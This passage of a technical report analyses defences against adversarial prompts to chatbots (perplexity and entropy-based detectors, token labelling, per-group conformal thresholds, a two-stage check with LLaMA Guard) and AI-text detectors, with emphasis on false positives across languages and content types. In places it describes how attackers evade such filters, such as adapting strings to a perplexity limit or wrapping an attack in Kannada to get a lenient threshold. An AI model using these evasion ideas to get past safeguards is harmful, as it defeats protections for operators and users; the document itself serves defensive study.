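| Strict | 99% | 5% | 99 | 50,000 | 10,000 false alarms |

Each setting has to be compared with the next more lenient one rather than with no filter. The medium setting is better than no filter if a missed attack does more harm than about 105 false alarms. But if a missed attack does as much harm as 200 false alarms, the lenient setting is better than the medium one, because the medium setting catches only 15 more attacks and raises 600 more false alarms for each of them.

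The costs also determine the best rule for a single text. If Λ(x) is its likelihood ratio, with attacks in the numerator, the filter should flag it when

Λ(x) > (A/M) × (1 − π)/π

If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a filter should flag a prompt only when its text is at least about 10 times as probable among attacks as among legitimate prompts. A perplexity filter can't apply this rule directly, because perplexity is not a likelihood ratio. Lowering the perplexity limit to catch more attacks therefore also flags many prompts that the rule would pass, however the two errors are weighted.

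How bad a false positive is, compared with a miss, depends on what happens to flagged text, so a company that only delays flagged messages can justify a stricter threshold than one that refuses them. Schools often need a more lenient threshold. If a fifth of the essays are machine-written and a false accusation is as bad as missing 100 machine-written essays, a teacher should accuse a student only if the likelihood ratio is above 100 × 0.8/0.2, or 400. Jabarian and Imas likewise recommend a low cap on false positives in education, even if more machine text gets through.

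The case for a strict setting also depends on the filter's recall against the attacks it will face. If an attacker can send 20 different strings and the filter catches each with an independent probability of 95%, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. Attackers who know the filter can do better, as Boreiko and colleagues did when they adapted an attack to their own perplexity limit. If a strict threshold hardly reduces the success of determined attackers, even a very high M doesn't justify many false alarms.

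Finally, the formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful. In the earlier example, the affected group's 30,000 prompts would come from 600 people if each sent 50 a day. They would get about 6,000 false alarms a day, or about 10 each, while the other 19,400 users would share about 3,900. If a person's tenth false alarm of the day does more harm than the first, an average A understates the harm, and the company should weight each alarm by how many the same person has already had.

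## Ways to reduce false positives and what each gives up

Loosening the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false positives, but the filter then catches fewer attacks. Other methods change the score, use different thresholds for different texts, or make a flag less harmful. Some of these help only certain texts. Correcting for length clears short messages but not long error logs, and retraining on difficult harmless examples helps mainly with similar ones. Normalising scores can shift the errors to other writers.

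### Looking for a lasting rise in uncertainty

An attack string usually follows an ordinary request, so a filter can look for the point where the text changes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues do this with the model's uncertainty before each token, which they measure by its entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability that v comes next. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and about 2.3 if it considers ten tokens equally likely. The detector works in four steps:

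1. It computes the entropy at each token of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a company puts before every conversation. The median, μ, serves as the normal level. The normal spread, σ, is 1.4826 times the median distance from μ.
2. For each token of the user's message, it computes how far the entropy lies above or below normal, Z = (H − μ)/σ.
3. It adds these values to a running sum, W, which starts at zero and returns to zero whenever it would become negative.
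4. It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. The last point at which W was zero marks the probable start of the attack string.

A rare name may raise the entropy for a token or two, but the running sum soon falls again. A lasting rise adds up even if it is small. Alshaalan and Rodrigues illustrate the method with a threshold of h = 43.9 for LLaMA-2-7B. A message whose entropy stayed half a unit above normal would reach that threshold after 88 tokens.

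On the perplexity-matched prompts, where plain perplexity did no better than guessing, the new detector had F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.85 across six models, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed filters. On LLaMA-2-7B, 20% of the new detector's alarms were for harmless prompts, compared with 34% to 45% for windowed filters.

These percentages are the shares of alarms that were false, not false positive rates, and they depend on half of the test prompts being attacks. Together with the F1 score of 0.82, the 20% share implies that the detector flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts, roughly half the rate of the best windowed filter.

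In a separate test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured false positive rates directly while making the harmless prompts less and less predictable:

| Perplexity of harmless prompts compared with fluent attacks | Flagged by the new detector | Flagged by a windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | 29% | 37% |
| Twice as high | 20% | 49% |
| Three times as high | 18% | 99% |

The 99% is partly a result of the researchers choosing the thresholds that gave the best F1 score each time. In a test with nearly equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, a filter that flags everything still scores about 0.65. They also left out Swahili and Finnish because the tokeniser splits them in extreme ways, although a public chatbot would have to handle both. The new detector's advantage depends on knowing the attacks in advance. When the researchers set the thresholds without one family of attacks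 and then tested on that family, it did no better than the best windowed filter.

A message that switches from prose to code could still trigger an alarm. The detector counts only rises in entropy, so Java might not trigger one if the model knows the language well, because the grammar makes many tokens nearly certain. A terminal log or a table of part numbers could keep entropy above normal for much longer, and at 0.3 units above normal, about 150 tokens would be enough for an alarm. A message in an unfamiliar language could trigger an alarm even if nothing changes within it, because the detector compares it with the system prompt rather than with its own beginning.

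Long messages can also be wrongly flagged, because the sum can climb by chance. If the Z values were independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the sum would reach 43.9 after about 1,900 tokens on average (43.9²), or roughly 1,400 English words. Subtracting a small constant at each step prevents this. But when Alshaalan and Rodrigues subtracted 0.5, the F1 score fell, and on two of the six models it dropped below that of the best windowed filter.

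### Judging tokens together with their neighbours

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, label each token as natural or as part of an attack. They assume that natural tokens follow a language model's probabilities and that an attack picks tokens at random. Their filter chooses the labels with the lowest total cost:

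cost = −Σ log P(token | its label) + λ × (number of label changes) + μ × (number of attack labels)

The default settings are λ = 20 and μ = −1. If an attack can use any of 50,000 tokens, labeling a token as part of the attack adds a penalty of log 50,000 − 1, or about 9.8, while labeling it as natural adds a penalty equal to the token's surprise. Comparing the two penalties is close to using a likelihood ratio.

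The penalty for label changes means that an isolated oddity, such as a drug name or a foreign word, will almost never cause a flag. To label a single token in the middle of a message as an attack, the filter has to change labels twice, for a total penalty of 40. It does so only if the token's surprise is above 49.8, which means a probability below about 2 × 10⁻²². If neighbouring tokens each have a surprise of 15, eight are enough to cause a flag in the middle of a message, and four are enough at the end, where the label changes only once.

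A text that is improbable throughout needs no label changes, so its neighbours do not protect it. But the filter would flag it only if its perplexity were above about 18,000 (e^9.8). Even a random identifier split into three-character tokens would pass, with a perplexity of 4,096.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 optimised prompts and 107 ordinary English requests. It made no mistakes with any of eight reference models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Even with no false alarms in 107 ordinary requests, the true false positive rate for similar requests could be almost 3%. The requests contained no long pasted documents, program code or text in other languages.

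A larger reference model helped locate the attack. With the default settings, about 11% of the tokens that the smallest GPT-2 marked as an attack were not part of one. With settings tuned for each model, this share was 0.6% for the smallest GPT-2 and zero for the largest Llama 2. These errors matter if the filter deletes the marked tokens instead of blocking the message.

This leniency also lets fluent attacks pass. The filter rates a string with a perplexity of 100 as far more likely to be natural than random, however long it is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need changes if attackers stop producing highly improbable strings.

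### Using a reference model that knows the language

A reference model trained on Kannada or code gives ordinary Kannada or code higher probabilities, although random identifiers and part numbers stay improbable.

The simplest arrangement is to identify the language of each message and send it to a matching model. Each model then needs its own threshold. Messages that mix languages fit none of the models well, and the language of short messages is hard to identify.

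A company can run several models and average the probabilities they give to the whole text, which avoids having to identify the language. If one of ten models suits the text, the average is at least a tenth of that model's probability, so the total surprise is at most ln 10, or about 2.3, higher than with that model alone. If the models share a tokeniser, this raises perplexity by at most about 2% over 100 tokens and 26% over a window of ten. However, every message has to go through all ten models. Each additional model also makes an attack string more likely to look ordinary, especially if the model was trained on code, since many attack strings contain code fragments.

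Direct comparisons of false positive rates between general and matched reference models are hard to find. Hu and colleagues compared eight models but used only English, so their test doesn't show how much a matched model would help with other languages.

Another option is to translate each message into English before scoring it. This could work for an ordinary Kannada question, but translation programs tend to produce fluent English and may smooth out the nonsense the filter is meant to catch. Code, names and reference numbers would come through largely unchanged, so translation would probably not help with them. Translation is even less suitable for AI-text detectors, because it turns a person's essay into machine-generated text.

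Translation may be more useful for creating training data. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated English jailbreaks and harmless prompts into other languages and back into English. They kept only translations that preserved the meaning and still worked as an attack or as a normal request. The collection covered 11 languages, with 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks.

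Their classifier had an average F1 score of 97.1% on languages that were not in its training data, which means at most about six false alarms for every 100 attacks caught. However, it detects readable jailbreaks rather than nonsense strings, and translated prompts may be tidier than messages people write in their own language. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier handles slang, spelling mistakes or mixed languages.

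### Setting a threshold for each kind of text

A company can keep its current score and set a separate threshold for each group, instead of looking for a score that treats all texts equally. For AI-text detectors, Smirnov's no-go result suggests that such a score may be hard to find.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, set thresholds for AI-text detectors with a method called conformal prediction. It needs only legitimate texts:

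1. Collect n legitimate texts from the group and compute their scores, with higher scores meaning more suspicious.
2. Choose the highest acceptable false positive rate, α.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

For 999 texts and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. A new text from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold. With 99 texts, the threshold is the highest score in the sample. With fewer, no score in the sample is high enough, and the filter can't flag anything in that group without giving up the guarantee.

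The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the company might have collected. With 99 texts, there is about a 14% chance that the real false positive rate is above 2% (0.98⁹⁹). With 999 texts, the chance is about 0.5%.

The table shows an invented example for a perplexity filter:

| Kind of text | Share of legitimate messages | Flagged with one threshold of 400 | Threshold that flags 1% |
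|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 90% | 0.3% | 250 |
| Program code | 7% | 6% | 1,100 |
| Kannada | 3% | 10% | 1,800 |

Separate thresholds leave the overall false positive rate at about 1% but spread the errors evenly across groups. People who write English prose get more than three times as many false positives as before, and an attack with a perplexity of 1,000 now passes if the filter treats it as code or Kannada. Some messages belong to several groups, such as a question in Kannada about a Python program. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the method to overlapping groups.

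Separate thresholds can also improve detection. Zhu and colleagues grouped texts by length and used 5,000 human texts from each dataset to set the thresholds. The table gives the share of machine text that two detectors caught when false positives were limited to 0.5%.

| Detector | Dataset | One threshold | One threshold per length group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | MAGE | 24% | 73% |
| Binoculars | RealDet | 74% | 84% |
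| Fast-DetectGPT | MAGE | 49% | 51% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | RealDet | 52% | 69% |

Longer texts tended to get higher scores, so a single threshold high enough to avoid flagging long human texts let many short machine texts through. The limit on false positives holds only for texts like those in the calibration sample. When Zhu and colleagues set the thresholds using only news, only scientific abstracts or only online answers, false positive rates on other datasets were higher than with mixed samples.

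*Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues, 2025) divided English texts into 60 groups by length, formality, sentiment and inferred personality, and set thresholds by group. Across nine detectors, this reduced the average gap between the highest and lowest group false positive rates from 95 to 43 percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed, at about 63%.

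This is weaker evidence for separate thresholds than it seems. All the group thresholds listed in the paper are above 0.93, while the single thresholds in the comparison were 0.5 and about 0.29. A single high threshold would also have flagged fewer human texts in every group, which might have narrowed the gap. The groups were also small, averaging about 80 of the 4,779 test texts, with about half of those written by humans. If every group had a true false positive rate of 10%, chance alone would produce a gap of around 20 points between the highest and lowest measured rates in 60 such groups.

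The method also depends on putting each text in the right group. Suppose the filter mistakes 10% of Kannada messages for English, perhaps because people typed them in Latin letters, and 20% of those exceed the English threshold. The false positive rate for Kannada is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, instead of the target 1%. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers cases where the system has only a probability for each group. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) leaves wrong group labels to future work.

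If a filter infers the group from the text, an attacker can also choose the group. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) and *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) study people who change their data to get a better verdict, but both assume that nobody can change their group, so they don't cover this case. In the invented example, an attacker could surround a string with Kannada sentences to get the threshold of 1,800. The strict threshold of 250 would then inconvenience people who write English without stopping that attacker. Basing the group on the product may be safer, so that a coding assistant has a higher threshold than a bank's help desk, whatever the text looks like.

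### Sending flagged text to a second check

A flag does less harm if it leads to another check instead of a refusal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this with their detector as the first stage and LLaMA Guard, a language model from Meta that classifies harmful requests, as the second. LLaMA Guard took about half a second per prompt on a powerful graphics processor. The first stage adds almost no computation because it reuses probabilities that the chatbot already computes.

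The dataset contained 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks. The harmless prompts were deliberately hard to classify, with about three times the perplexity of fluent attacks. The numbers below for attacks caught and harmless prompts blocked are estimates from the reported precision and recall.

| | LLaMA Guard alone | With the detector as a first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that LLaMA Guard checked | 17,297 | 9,996 |
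| Attacks caught, of 724 | About 615 | About 595 |
| Harmless prompts blocked, of 16,573 | About 185 | About 140 |

The first stage saved 42% of the calls to LLaMA Guard and cut the number of wrongly blocked prompts by about a quarter, but let about 20 more attacks through. With the second version of LLaMA Guard, it saved 34%. The best windowed filters saved 18% and 14%, and perplexity over the whole prompt saved almost nothing. The researchers chose these thresholds to save as many calls as possible without lowering the rounded F1 score. At the thresholds with the highest unrounded F1 scores, their detector saved 22% and 17%.

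To achieve the 42% saving, the first stage flagged at least 56% of the harmless prompts. That would be absurd for a filter that refuses what it flags, but here most of those people only waited half a second. The number of refusals depends on how often both stages make a mistake on the same text:

F = F₁ × F₂

F₁ is the share of legitimate texts that the first stage flags, and F₂ is the share of those flagged texts that the second stage blocks. A second check is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. A second perplexity filter would add little, because it would flag mostly the same texts. LLaMA Guard classifies a prompt by what it asks for, so it is unlikely to block an error log. It may be less reliable for a Kannada message, since Jiang and colleagues point out that researchers have developed and tested most such defences in English and other dominant languages.

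Recall multiplies in the same way because an attack succeeds if it fools either stage. If the first stage catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 85% of those, together they catch only 81%. A company that can't accept this loss could send every message to the second check, but it would save nothing.

### Auditing each group before release

An audit measures false positives in each language and type of content before deployment. The tester fixes the threshold, runs the filter on legitimate messages from each group, and counts how many it flags. If attacks are as rare as one in 10,000, the tester can use a random sample of real messages without labelling them first, because a sample of 500 would most likely contain no attacks. But reading private messages raises legal and ethical problems, so testers may need consent or messages written for the audit.

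The number of messages depends on the difference that the audit has to detect. Suppose a rate of 1% is acceptable and a rate of 3% is not. The tester needs a rule that rarely fails a good filter and usually fails a bad one:

| Messages per group | Fail the filter at | Chance of failing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of failing if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 flags | 2% | 35% |
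| 300 | 7 flags | 3% | 80% |
| 500 | 10 flags | 3% | 93% |

A useful audit needs at least about 300 messages per group, and 500 is better. With 100, it would miss a bad filter about two times out of three.

These numbers assume that the messages are independent, which is not true if a few people write most of them. If each person contributes ten messages and the correlation between flags on the same person's messages is 0.3, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as high. The 500 messages then give only as much precision as about 135 independent ones, so it is better to take one message from each of 500 people.

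Language and content also need to vary separately. If the Kannada sample consists of chat messages and the English sample of business letters, a difference in flag rates could come from the language or the content. Li and Wan faced a similar problem with AI-text detectors and used an analysis of variance to separate the effects of English proficiency, language environment, academic field and gender. A company could instead collect chat messages, code questions and pasted documents in every language. For 20 languages, that makes 60 groups, or 30,000 messages at 500 per group.

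Even if the filter's true rate is 1% in all 60 groups, about two will reach ten flags by chance and fail. The tester should therefore retest failing groups with new messages before changing anything. If the company then adjusts a threshold, it needs another fresh sample to check the result. A new reference model or tokeniser also requires a new audit.
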